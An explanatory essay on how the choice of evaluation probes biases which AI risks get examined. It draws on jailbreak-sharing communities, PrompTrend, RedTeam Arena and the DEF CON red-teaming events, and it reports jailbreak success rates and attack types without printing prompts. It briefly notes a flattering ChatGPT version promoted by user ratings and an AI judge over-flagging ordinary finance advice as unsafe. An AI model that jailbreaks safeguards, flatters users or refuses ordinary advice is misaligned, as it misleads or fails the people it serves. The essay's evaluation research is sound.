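# How the way probes are selected biases which AI risks get examined

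## What a probe is, and why someone has to choose

Developers, governments and outside researchers test AI systems such as chatbots mostly by asking a question, setting a task or attempting an attack, and looking at how the system responds. Each such attempt is a probe. Nobody can run every probe worth running, so someone has to choose which ones to run, and that choice shapes which risks people hear about. A company that asks its chatbot ten thousand questions about weapons and none about medicine doses will learn a lot about how the chatbot answers weapons questions, but it won't find out whether the chatbot gets doses wrong.

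A probe can be one line of text or an afternoon-long task for an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. A benchmark is a fixed set of probes with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on many models. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its flaws. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, red-teamers can adapt their probes to the system they are testing, which a benchmark does not allow. Often they are looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Testers usually start from a threat model, a statement of who might cause or suffer harm, how, and in what setting. A threat model about a lonely teenager asking for diet advice calls for different probes than one about a gang planning a bank fraud.

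### What a probe costs

The evaluation budget is the limited money, time, expert attention and computation available for running and judging probes. A plain chat question uses very little of it. At the prices listed in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a page-long answer costs about 0.03 cents on a cheap model and about 5 cents on an expensive one.

Agents are more expensive to test, because one task can take many steps and the tester pays for all of them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), a project that puts many agents through the same tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or a little under $2 each. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found in the project's records that a single task on one coding benchmark cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. The most expensive single pass through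 a benchmark cost $2,829. Testing is still expensive with newer models. In October 2026, *Video2World* (2026) reported that running nine methods on 222 tasks cost about $9,700 in fees and took 1,044 hours of agent time, or nearly $5 and half an hour per attempt.

Most of these figures cover only one attempt per task. Models behave partly at random, so careful testers repeat each probe. Hugging Face estimates that running each probe eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000. Developers also test again after each change. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes development cycles with dozens of test runs, each costing several hundred dollars even on one of the cheaper coding benchmarks.

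Then somebody has to decide whether each answer was a failure. For agents that carry out security tests, *PentestJudge* (2025) priced a human expert at $120 an hour. An AI judge did the same job for $0.82 a case, about 115 times less, with some loss of accuracy. That implies a human verdict costs around $94 per case, far more than most probes cost to run. So testers rely on AI judges, which also need checking. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that "we don't have scrutiny of how good these judges are". Experts also spend time working out the threat model and writing the probes before any are run.

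### Why the possible probes outnumber any budget

Every detail that can vary multiplies the number of possible probes. With 1,000 topics, 20 ways of wording a question about each, 50 languages and 10 different conversations that might have come before, there are ten million probes. Running each one once costs $100,000 at one cent per probe, or $50 million at the $5 of an agent task, not counting the cost of judging the answers. People probably bring more than 1,000 topics to a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system might fail, because the possible uses are too diverse.

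Users also test AI systems by using them, and on a much larger scale. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user sent one message, there would be about 46,000 messages for every run the leaderboard project paid for.

Careful selection lets a tester learn more from a limited budget, but the best method depends on what the tester wants to know. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing 100 tasks from a coding benchmark of 500. Spreading the selection across task types and lengths cut the cost of testing one agent from $225 to $47 and gave an estimate of its overall success rate accurate to within 0.8 percentage points. A different method was better for finding failures. When an AI judge picked the tasks that looked hardest,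 53.0% of them exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of tasks picked at random.

### Four ways of deciding

A selection method is the procedure that decides which probes people run. Four are in wide use, and real tests often mix them.

Probes can be chosen collectively, by popularity. People post them online, others copy and vote for the ones they like, and those get run again and again. Because the reward is attention, this favours probes that produce startling results that fit in a screenshot.

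In expert curation, researchers, company staff or officials list risks and write probes for them. They know the field, and they also answer to employers, funders and peer reviewers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses a common complaint that companies' own red teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would name.

Bounties and prizes split the choice of probes between an organiser, who announces what counts as a failure and what it pays, and outsiders, who decide what to try within those rules. Someone competing for money has good reason to look for the failures with the highest expected payout per hour, which may not be the most harmful ones.

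In automated generation, an AI model writes the probes, and often another model, the judge, scores the answers. People still decide what to probe, but indirectly, through the instructions and the scoring rule. For example, the software behind *CART* (2026) first scans the risk categories broadly, then returns to those with recent failures or high scores. It uses the score as the reward, so whatever the judge scores highly gets more probes.

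### Where selection can bias the result

A test's coverage is the share of a stated list of risks that at least some probes test. A coverage gap is a risk on that list, or a group of users, that few or no probes test. Researchers can measure these gaps by counting how many benchmark questions are about each risk or group. But coverage reflects only part of the bias that selection can introduce through three choices: which risks are eligible, how many probes each one gets, and which findings the judges accept as failures.

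Before anyone writes a probe, someone decides which risks are eligible for testing. In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a red-teaming exercise that any adult living in the United States could join. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled, and that the organisers wanted a mix of backgrounds. The organisers chose the three scenarios in advance: getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film guide to reveal spoilers. However varied the participants were, the exercise could not examine risks outside these scenarios, such as a chatbot deepening a user's depression.

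Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*: "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery." They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found instructions that ranged from an open invitation to make the AI misbehave to a single named risk with its own subcategories. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, changing the instructions while keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. The experiment measured how often attacks worked, not which risks came up, but it is good evidence that the choices of the people who write the instructions still matter when red-teaming is automated.

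The number of probes per risk is easy to overlook, because a single probe is enough to make a risk count as covered. A tester could use 9,991 of 10,000 probes on one risk and one probe on each of nine others, and truthfully report that all ten risks were covered.

Acceptance comes last, and it can undo good choices at the other two points. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six AI judges the same answers to about 350 prompts. The judges were fairly consistent about violence but much less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge marked most of the answers in those fields unsafe, on the ground that an AI model should not give such advice, while the others mostly let them pass. The test would therefore show a serious problem with that judge and almost none with any of the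 others. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a stronger model would not settle the part of the disagreement that is about what "unsafe" means.

### The arithmetic of splitting a budget

Let q be the chance that one probe exposes a failure, and n the number of probes. One probe misses the failure with probability 1−q. All n of them miss it with probability (1−q)^n. So the chance of seeing the failure at least once is

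1−(1−q)^n

Software engineers use the same formula for intermittent bugs. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), for example, calculates that a bug occurring in 10% of runs takes 44 runs to catch with 99% probability.

Suppose a tester has 100 probes and two risks to examine. A probe aimed at the first risk exposes a failure 5% of the time, and a probe aimed at the second does so 1% of the time.

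| Probes on first / second risk | Chance of detecting the 5% failure | Chance of detecting the 1% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 99.4% | 0% |
| 90 / 10 | 99.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 / 50 | 92.3% | 39.5% |

Moving 40 probes from the first risk to the second lowers the chance of catching the first failure by 6.7 percentage points and raises the chance of catching the second by 29.9. Additional probes quickly become less useful once a risk has plenty. Ninety probes catch the 5% failure with 99% probability, so more would add almost nothing. The 1% failure would need 459 probes for the same probability, and some failures are too rare to catch reliably with any practical number of probes.

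The formula assumes that the probes are independent, but in practice they often are not. Asgari and colleagues note a long-standing observation in software testing that failures cluster among similar inputs. Suppose the 50 probes on the first risk are five questions, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings of a question succeed or fail together. Then n is effectively 5, and the chance of detection drops from 92.3% to 22.6%.

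It also assumes a reliable judge. A judge that misses half of all failures halves q, which cuts the 39.5% in the table to 22.2%. Judges also report failures that didn't happen. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked AI judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they often performed close to chance on the output of attacks, and that many reported success rates were too high as a result.

### Clean results and equal splits

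When n is zero, the formula gives zero for any q. With no probes on a risk, the test comes out clean whether the failure never happens or happens every time, so the result carries no information. A handful of probes is only slightly better. Ten probes will miss the 1% failure about 90% of the time. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that failing to identify a risk through red-teaming does not show that the risk is low. Readers of a summary that reads "no failures found" can't tell these cases apart unless the tester also publishes the number of probes per risk.

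The table supports an equal split only if the two failures matter about equally. Suppose the 5% failure is dangerous dosing advice and the 1% failure is an invented film title. If we weight each chance of detection by the severity of the failure, the 90/10 split beats the 50/50 split once the dosing advice is more than about four and a half times as bad as the invented title.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this on records of 824 trials of an airline customer-service agent in 70 scenarios. They scored each scenario for the damage a failure would do, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an action that cannot be undone. With a budget of 50 trials, an equal split found 25% of the severity-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found. A method that favoured severe scenarios and learned from failures as it went found 86%.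 The equal split used about a third of its trials on scenarios with no recorded failures. The gap narrows as the budget grows, and at 700 trials the equal split found 81% and the other method nearly 100%.

Their total rises with each failed trial, so ten failures in one scenario count as much as one failure in each of ten equally severe scenarios. This suits a company that wants to know how badly its agent could hurt customers, but it suits a search for unknown problems less well, because a method can score highly by returning to a problem it has already found.

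Spreading probes evenly also has a mixed record. *STADS* (2018) describes early experiments in software testing in which sampling from every part of the input space found only slightly more errors than sampling at random. The better argument for an even split is that nobody knows q for each risk before a test, and the severity scores are somebody's judgement. If that person wrongly rates a risk as trivial, a severity-weighted method will give it too few probes, and the lack of failures found will seem to confirm the rating.

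## Popularity: attacks and tests that online communities share and vote for

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting jailbreaks for it on Reddit, on the chat service Discord and on websites that collect prompts. No one coordinated the posting. Attacks that became popular spread to other sites in new versions, and most of the others soon disappeared.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 accounts had shared by December 2023. It groups prompts with similar wording into 131 families, most of them tiny. A small family typically lasted 42 days and appeared in two places, while the large ones lasted 208 days on average and appeared in seven. One website, JailbreakChat, let users vote on how well each prompt worked.

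An attack's popularity was a mediocre predictor of how well it worked. The researchers tried 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from the rest on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, then repeated the test on later versions.

| Result on GPT-3.5 | Large families | Small families |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate, March 2023 version | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| Prompts that worked more than 95% of the time, March 2023 version | 27.3% | 12.4% |
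| Average attack success rate, November 2023 version | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Success rate of the best prompt, November 2023 version | 47.7% | 86.7% |

In March, a tester looking for highly effective attacks would have done better with the popular ones. By November, a tester relying on popular attacks would have concluded that even the best attack failed more than half the time, although a prompt from an obscure family still worked 87% of the time. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard against jailbreaks. Developers can also read Reddit, so they probably block the best-known attacks first.

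The crowd also chose only half of each probe, the jailbreak prompt. The researchers supplied the harmful questions that went with it by taking 13 topics from OpenAI's usage policy and having GPT-4 write 30 questions on each. The effect of jailbreaks varied widely by topic. For illegal activity, they raised the share of questions that GPT-3.5 answered from 5.3% to 51.7%. For health advice the share rose only from 60.0% to 61.6%, and for political lobbying it fell from 96.7% to 89.6%. The study counted any real answer as a success, whether or not it was correct. But people mostly don't need a jailbreak to get bad health advice from a chatbot, so they are unlikely to report it on a jailbreak forum.

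### From forum post to risk score

For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues built software that collects attacks from online communities, scores each one for risk and runs it on commercial models. From January to May 2025, they monitored Reddit, Discord, Twitter/X, security forums and GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Popularity affects the selection from the start. On Reddit, the software prioritises threads with more than 0.3 comments per upvote, because the researchers treat engagement as a sign of an important discovery. The ratio favours discussion over upvotes, so a thread with 10 upvotes and 4 comments passes, while one with 5,000 upvotes and 1,000 comments does not. The software also puts more effort into sources where it has found attacks before, so it has fewer chances to find them in communities that looked unpromising early on.

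The researchers then filtered the posts using 127 keywords adapted from standard lists of security threats. They used a language model to assess whether the remaining posts were relevant to security and how much damage the attack could do. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 attacks: 85 from Discord (43%), 62 from Reddit (31%), 36 from GitHub (18%), 15 from security forums (8%) and none from Twitter/X.

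They rewrote the attacks in 71 ways and sent them to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced clearly harmful content. The models refused 52.9% of the time, and nearly all the other answers were ambiguous. Which company's models looked safer depended on where the attacks came from:

| Source of the attacks | Success rate on Anthropic's models | Success rate on OpenAI's models |
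|---|---|---|
| Discord | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub | 0.9% | 1.8% |

A tester who took attacks only from Discord would find Anthropic's models more than twice as easy to break as OpenAI's, while one who used only GitHub would find the reverse. Gasmi and colleagues link this to the kind of attack each community prefers. Psychological attacks made up 52% of those from Discord, whereas 67% of those from GitHub were technical. The differences are small in absolute terms, and both companies have long since replaced these models, so the ranking is of little use now. But any comparison of models that uses attacks from a single community could be skewed in the same way.

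### Numbers that do not add up

Some of the paper's counts conflict, which makes its success rates harder to trust. Running 198 attacks in 71 versions on nine models takes 126,522 attempts, but Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 and attribute the extra ones to retries after technical errors. However, 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of files they had before removing duplicates. The paper also reports 22,152 test runs, which is exactly 312 × 71.

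They probably tested all 312 files. If so, an attack that people had reposted in slightly different words counted several times. This would add a second, accidental popularity bias by weighting the success rates towards the attacks that forums copied most.

It is also unclear why the collection is so small. The paper describes filters that cut a daily stream of 2.1 million posts to 43,000 candidates and then to 2,800 unique vulnerabilities that qualified for scoring. Yet the 198 attacks came from a pool of 352. The larger figures may describe the system's capacity rather than what it collected in this study. If the system did find 2,800 vulnerabilities, the researchers tested about 7% of them and didn't explain how they chose which ones.

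The average risk score has a similar problem. The paper gives 23.7, but combining its averages for the four sources gives 26.8. The counts for each source do add up to 198, and the scoring formula is clear, so the argument below relies mainly on those.

### Why no attack scored above 47

The risk score runs from 0 to about 100. For this study it had three equally weighted parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

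score = 0.33 × harm + 0.33 × sophistication + 0.33 × community adoption

Community adoption measures how much engagement an attack has received. Scores up to 33 count as low risk, 34 to 66 as moderate and 67 or more as high. The highest score was 47, and Gasmi and colleagues infer that "truly severe threats remain rare in community forums".

The formula can't support this conclusion, because an attack can be as harmful as the scale allows and still get a modest score. Here are three imaginary examples:

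| Attack | Harm | Sophistication | Adoption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenious, but nobody has shared it | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66 |
| Very simple, and everyone has shared it | 100 | 0 | 100 | 66 |
| Fairly simple, and few people have shared it | 100 | 20 | 20 | 46 |

None of them counts as high risk. The third would fit within the range the researchers observed, so some of their 198 attacks could have had the maximum harm score.

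Whether the collection contains any attacks in the top band also depends on where that band starts. It originally started at 40, so it included the attacks that scored 42 to 47. The researchers then noticed that these attacks worked less often than those scoring 34 to 41, and they redrew the bands so that success rose with risk again.

Another possible explanation for the low scores is that severe attacks exist but the sources and filters miss them. Gasmi and colleagues acknowledge that the most serious attacks probably stay in private research or criminal forums. Shen and colleagues found that some Discord users asked others not to spread prompts to public sites. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. PrompTrend also covers only English-language forums, and its keyword filter may miss posts that use none of the usual security vocabulary. For example, a parent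 who writes that a chatbot told her son to double his insulin is reporting a severe failure, but it isn't an attack and she is unlikely to describe it in security jargon.

Severe attacks may well be rare on the forums, but the scores would look much the same if they were common. Researchers could test this by having people rate a random sample of the rejected posts for harm alone, then comparing them with the posts that passed the filters. For now, the results support only the claim that no attack among the English-language posts that passed these filters combined great harm with high sophistication and wide sharing.

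Popularity belongs in some risk scores, because a company deciding which jailbreak to block this week should consider how many people are using it. But expected damage depends on the number of users multiplied by the harm each can do, and PrompTrend adds the two. A harmless trick that everyone shares gets 33 points for adoption alone, when multiplying would give it zero.

### One game, one theme

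Communities can also produce many probes when someone else picks the subject. In September 2024 LMSYS, the group behind the model-ranking site Chatbot Arena, launched a jailbreaking game with an online community of jailbreakers. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) reports that thousands of people were already competing for places on its leaderboard.

RedTeam Arena had only one game, Bad Words. According to the project page, the site picked a model and a rude phrase at random, and the player had 60 seconds to make the model say it. Players could try any approach, but they couldn't choose a different risk. The time limit also ruled out risks that emerge only in a long conversation, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging a user's delusions.

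The scoring treated each round as a match between a player and a pair made up of a model and a phrase, and it estimated the strength of the model and the phrase separately. With 10 models and 100 phrases, that means estimating 110 strengths instead of 1,000 (one for each pair), so the results become reliable after far fewer rounds. But the organisers used this method to answer only one narrow question, and they didn't even consider a "yes" to be a failure. They wrote that models which are easy to persuade "are not worse", only more controllable.

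LMSYS invited the public to suggest new phrases and games. This could have widened the coverage if players had proposed games about other risks and the organisers had built them. Until then, more players meant more probes of the same risk.

### What ordinary users can find

The best argument for popularity is that people who use AI systems every day run into problems that specialists don't think of, because they use the systems in more languages and more kinds of work than any red team could. Gasmi and colleagues argue that jailbreaks often circulate online for weeks or months before they appear in formal security tests. Their data, which come from a single snapshot, can't confirm this, but it is plausible for the well-known early jailbreaks.

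Some projects try to draw on this knowledge without making people compete for attention. In Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, anyone can register and submit prompts for image generators. The organisers want prompts that look safe but produce unsafe images, because filters for obviously bad requests tend to miss them. An ordinary user could trigger such a failure by accident.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, goes further with Weval, an open platform where anyone can write a whole test. Contributors write the prompts and list what a good answer should contain, try the test on live models for free, and then propose it for the public library through GitHub. The platform's instructions do not mention a public vote. Once a test is in the library, Weval runs it automatically, and an AI judge scores the answers against the contributor's criteria.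 Contributors therefore choose the risk, the probes and what counts as a failure, all of which an organiser would normally decide.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* gives examples of groups that might need their own tests. Activists in Taiwan want to know whether a model can summarise policy proposals without a political slant. Groups in Mexico that support victims of domestic violence need to know whether a model can counsel people in Spanish without adding to their trauma. Few people outside these groups would think of either test, and neither would go viral on Reddit. On Weval, a test can run without being popular.

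Somebody still has to write a test, which takes time, some confidence with software, and knowledge that the platform exists. A support group with two overworked employees may never find the time. Users also have to notice a failure before they can report it. People often can't tell that medical advice is wrong, and they may like an answer that is bad for them. In April 2025, for example, good user ratings helped a flattering version of ChatGPT reach the public.

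### Public votes on rules and priorities

No AI developer or official evaluator appears to let a public vote decide which tests it runs, although a vote might seem a fairer way to use what the public knows than waiting to see what spreads online. Fabraix, a company that sells security software for AI agents, runs the closest scheme. On its Playground site, anyone can propose a challenge in which people try to break an agent, and the community votes on the proposals. The company then considers the winner for launch, so the vote is advisory. The options are also narrow, because every challenge involves getting an agent to give up something it has instructions to protect.

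The largest public vote about testing priorities appears in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). In June 2023, the organisation asked 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, to compare pairs of statements about making AI safe, in order to find out which risks needed new tests. The organisers had written 92 of the 136 statements and participants the other 44, yet participants had written all of the top five. A random ranking would produce that result about 0.3% of the time. The organisers had evidently missed some of what people cared about most, or at least hadn't put it in words that appealed to them.

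The top-ranked statement was about people relying too much on technology they don't understand, so the organisers recommended tests for overreliance, such as measuring how often users accept false information from a chatbot. Most of the other top concerns were about regulation and oversight, which no set of probes can measure. OpenAI had agreed only to consider the results and respond. It replied that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation but did not commit to a specific test.

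A few months later, the same organisation and Anthropic let the public help decide a model's rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements. The researchers turned the winning statements into a constitution, a written set of principles, and trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

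To score the statements, the researchers used software to group participants who voted alike, which produced two groups. A statement's score was the share of the first group who agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.81. If everyone in one group agrees but only half of the other does, the score is 0.50, however large the first group is. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain as many separate ideas as Anthropic's.

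*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. But this protected only the two groups that the software found. Participants who had an unusual concern but otherwise voted like everyone else had no group of their own. The formula also counts "pass" as not agreeing, so a rule that matters a lot to a few people can lose because the others have no opinion about it.

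Although the public voted on the rules, the researchers chose how to test the models. They used standard benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics, social bias and political opinions, and paid people to compare the models' answers. They also wrote some prompts about points on which the two constitutions differed, so the vote indirectly influenced the testing. One of those points was accessibility. The public wanted answers that were easy to understand and suited to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not focus on. But the nearest benchmark measured stereotypes about disabled people, so a model could do well on it and still write answers that someone with a learning disability couldn't follow. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the models obeyed their constitutions, and suggest that tests designed for each constitution might work better.

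### Sharing ten places among 100 voters

If an evaluator let the public choose its tests, the result would depend heavily on how it counted the votes. Suppose there are 100 voters and room for ten tests. The voters fall into blocs of 60, 30 and 10, and each bloc approves only its own ten tests. The largest bloc might care about fraud, the next about bad legal advice, and the smallest about how the model treats speakers of a minority language.

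The simplest rule is to count approvals and take the top ten tests. Every fraud test gets 60 approvals, every legal test 30 and every language test 10, so fraud tests fill all ten places and 40 per cent of the voters get none of the tests they approved.

Proportional approval voting gives each bloc less credit for every extra test it wins. A voter's first approved test on the list adds 1 point, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The winning list is the one with the most points in total. If a bloc already has some tests on the list, one more would add this many points:

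| Tests the bloc already has | Bloc of 60 | Bloc of 30 | Bloc of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The ten largest numbers in the table are 60, 30, 30, 20, 15, 15, 12, 10, 10 and 10. Six belong to the largest bloc, three to the next and one to the smallest, in exact proportion to each bloc's number of voters. This list earns 212 points, compared with about 176 for ten fraud tests.

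The consensus score from Huang and colleagues would give a third result. If the software treated each bloc as a group, every test would have full agreement in one group and none in the other two. The score multiplies agreement across groups, so every test would score zero and none would pass. A consensus rule suits a search for principles that everyone can accept, but it is a poor way to choose tests, because people often overlook risks that only another group faces.

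Proportional voting handles that problem much better, but it still allocates tests by how many people worry about a risk, not by how bad the risk is. The smallest bloc gets only one test even if its members face the worst failures. A concern that only one voter in 100 shares would add 1 point, while the last test to make the list adds 10, so that voter would have to persuade nine others. Open proposals make this easier, as the success of the participants' own statements in the 2023 vote suggests.

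Neither rule helps with a risk that no voter knows about. Nobody proposes a test for it or would have a reason to approve one, so it gets no probes. Adding more voters helps only if one of them has come across the problem and recognised it. An evaluator who wants a chance of catching such risks would have to fill some places without a vote, for instance by checking a random sample of real conversations.

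## Two events at DEF CON: a fixed list of topics in 2023, an open bounty in 2024

An evaluator can offer prizes to outsiders who look for failures, instead of counting votes. The organisers still have to decide how much to let participants choose what to test. At DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, the organisers of two public red-teaming events made nearly opposite decisions. In August 2023, they gave participants a list of 21 failures to try to produce in a chatbot. A year later, they offered cash for any behaviour that contradicted one model's documentation. AI Village, a group of hackers and machine-learning specialists, helped to run both events.

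### Who chose the 21 challenges

The 2023 event lasted two and a half days and drew 2,244 participants. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each participant had 50 minutes to complete as many challenges as possible, and the top three scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied the models. Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that participants were assigned a model at random.

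The White House supported the 2023 event, and the organisers built the challenges around its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI, led the design with the White House, civil society groups and the companies that made the models. The companies therefore helped decide which failures of their own models would count.

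The venue imposed other limits. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* explains that the challenges had to suit both security hackers and the many teenagers at DEF CON. The organisers avoided subjects likely to distress people, and they dropped image generators because a disturbing picture has more psychological impact than text. This was a reasonable way to protect participants, but it also kept some of the most upsetting failures out of the test. For instance, none of the 21 challenges was about self-harm or medical advice, although participants could still have tried those subjects in the two challenges where any harmful response counted.

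The challenges didn't even cover the whole Blueprint. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, match each challenge to one or more of the Blueprint's principles. Fourteen go with safe and effective systems, eleven with discrimination, four with privacy, and four with notice and explanation. None goes with the fifth principle, that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and reach a human. That principle is probably missing because it would be hard to test by chatting with a model in a convention hall.

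Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote on behalf of the White House science office that the event showed how outsiders can find new risks. With a fixed list, outsiders could find new ways to produce the failures that the organisers already had in mind, but an unlisted kind of failure could earn points only if it fit one of the few open-ended challenges.

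### Where 17,469 conversations went

The organisers fixed the topics, but participants decided how much time to spend on each. Splitting 50 minutes equally would have left less than two and a half minutes per challenge, so most people had to choose among them. The platform presented the challenges in random order, so their position on the screen can't explain which ones people preferred.

Participants held 44% of their 17,469 conversations on the five most popular challenges and 11% on the five least popular. An even spread would have given each challenge about 832. The table combines the organisers' counts for six challenges with success rates from their later transparency report, as cited in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*.

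| What the model had to do | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Get some maths wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a landmark | 1,069 | 61% |
| Call some group of people less valuable than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority inconsistently | 191 | 40% |

The most popular challenge, with 2,350 conversations, was to make the model reveal a hidden credit card number. Participants had limited time, and they could see at once whether an attempt had worked. The least popular was to show that a model treated two groups inconsistently, which required asking about both groups and then arguing that the difference mattered. Misinformation about citizens' rights, which could lead someone to lose a vote or a tax refund, received only 275 conversations. The counts may partly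 reflect difficulty as well as preference, since people start a new conversation when an attempt fails.

These totals were spread across eight models, so each model had on average about 294 conversations about the credit card and 24 about inconsistent treatment. If we count each conversation as one independent probe, a failure that occurs 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the 294 credit card conversations, but only a 21% chance in the 24 about inconsistent treatment.

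### Three rates from the same 2,702 successes

According to the organisers' slides, participants submitted 6,384 conversations and the judges accepted 2,702. ITPro Today mistakenly gives 2,702 as the number of submissions. The slides put the acceptance rate at 45.39%, but these counts give 42.3%. The slides' rate would be correct if the judges had graded only 5,953 submissions, so perhaps they never graded the other 431.

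Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) divides the same 2,702 successes by all 17,469 conversations and gets 15.5%. Dividing by the number of messages that participants sent would be just as legitimate. They wrote about half of the 164,208 messages, so their success rate per message was roughly 3.3%.

None of these figures measures how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to cause failures. The rates among submissions are especially easy to misread, because people submitted a conversation only once they believed they had succeeded. The 76% for faulty maths is the share of submissions in which the judges agreed that the model had made a mistake, not the share of sums the models got wrong.

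Suppose one model gets one sum in 1,000 wrong, and participants submit only its real mistakes, so 100% of submissions succeed. Another model gets half its sums wrong, but participants carelessly submit all its answers, so 50% succeed. By success rate, the first model looks twice as bad, even though it makes mistakes 500 times less often.

A low acceptance rate is ambiguous too. The judges rejected four in five claims that a model had excused human rights violations. Perhaps the models rarely did so, or participants and judges disagreed about what counts as an excuse. Acceptance also depends on the participant's skill. The event's winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, twice the overall rate.

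The averages are even harder to interpret because they combine different kinds of models, which the organisers had agreed to keep anonymous. According to the transparency report, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies provided research models with little safety training, while others provided complete systems with extra layers of protection. An average across them doesn't describe any product that people were using.

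Still, the event produced one finding that a contest only about jailbreaks would probably have missed. A widely known jailbreak failed in all 580 attempts. Ordinary-looking questions containing a mistaken assumption worked much better, because the models tended to accept the mistake and elaborate on it. People ask such questions without meaning harm. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded Humane Intelligence, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots confirming users' mistaken beliefs.

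Five of the misinformation challenges, however, accepted only errors that the judges could verify on Wikipedia. This made judging quicker and more consistent, but it also meant that a wrong answer about, say, a small town's eviction rules would probably earn nothing.

### An open call for flaws in one model

In its announcement of the 2024 event, AI Village argued that a company can dismiss a single bad answer as a fluke, and asked participants for evidence that a model tends to give such answers. The only target this time was OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was meant to filter out harmful requests and answers.

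The 2024 event defined a flaw by reference to OLMo's model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Anyone whose report convinced the judges that the card needed changing received a bounty. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing organisation. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants filed 200 reports and received $7,400 of the $10,000 available, a small sum compared with later prize contests and company bounty programmes.

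The card claimed that OLMo was suitable for all common uses of a language model. The organisers knew this was far too ambitious, but they wanted to give participants as much as possible to disprove.

AI Village also told participants where to look. Its *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* listed ideas from easy to hard. The easiest was to choose a use that could be dangerous, such as medical advice or planning a scuba dive, and measure when the model was safe. The next was to show that OLMo could repeat a known AI incident, followed by testing it on people whom existing benchmarks overlook, such as the Māori. Getting past the filter was near the bottom of the list, with a warning that a few jailbreaks would not be enough. According to the *Rubric*, also from AI Village, it would be easier to win with something new than by disputing a result that published tests already covered.

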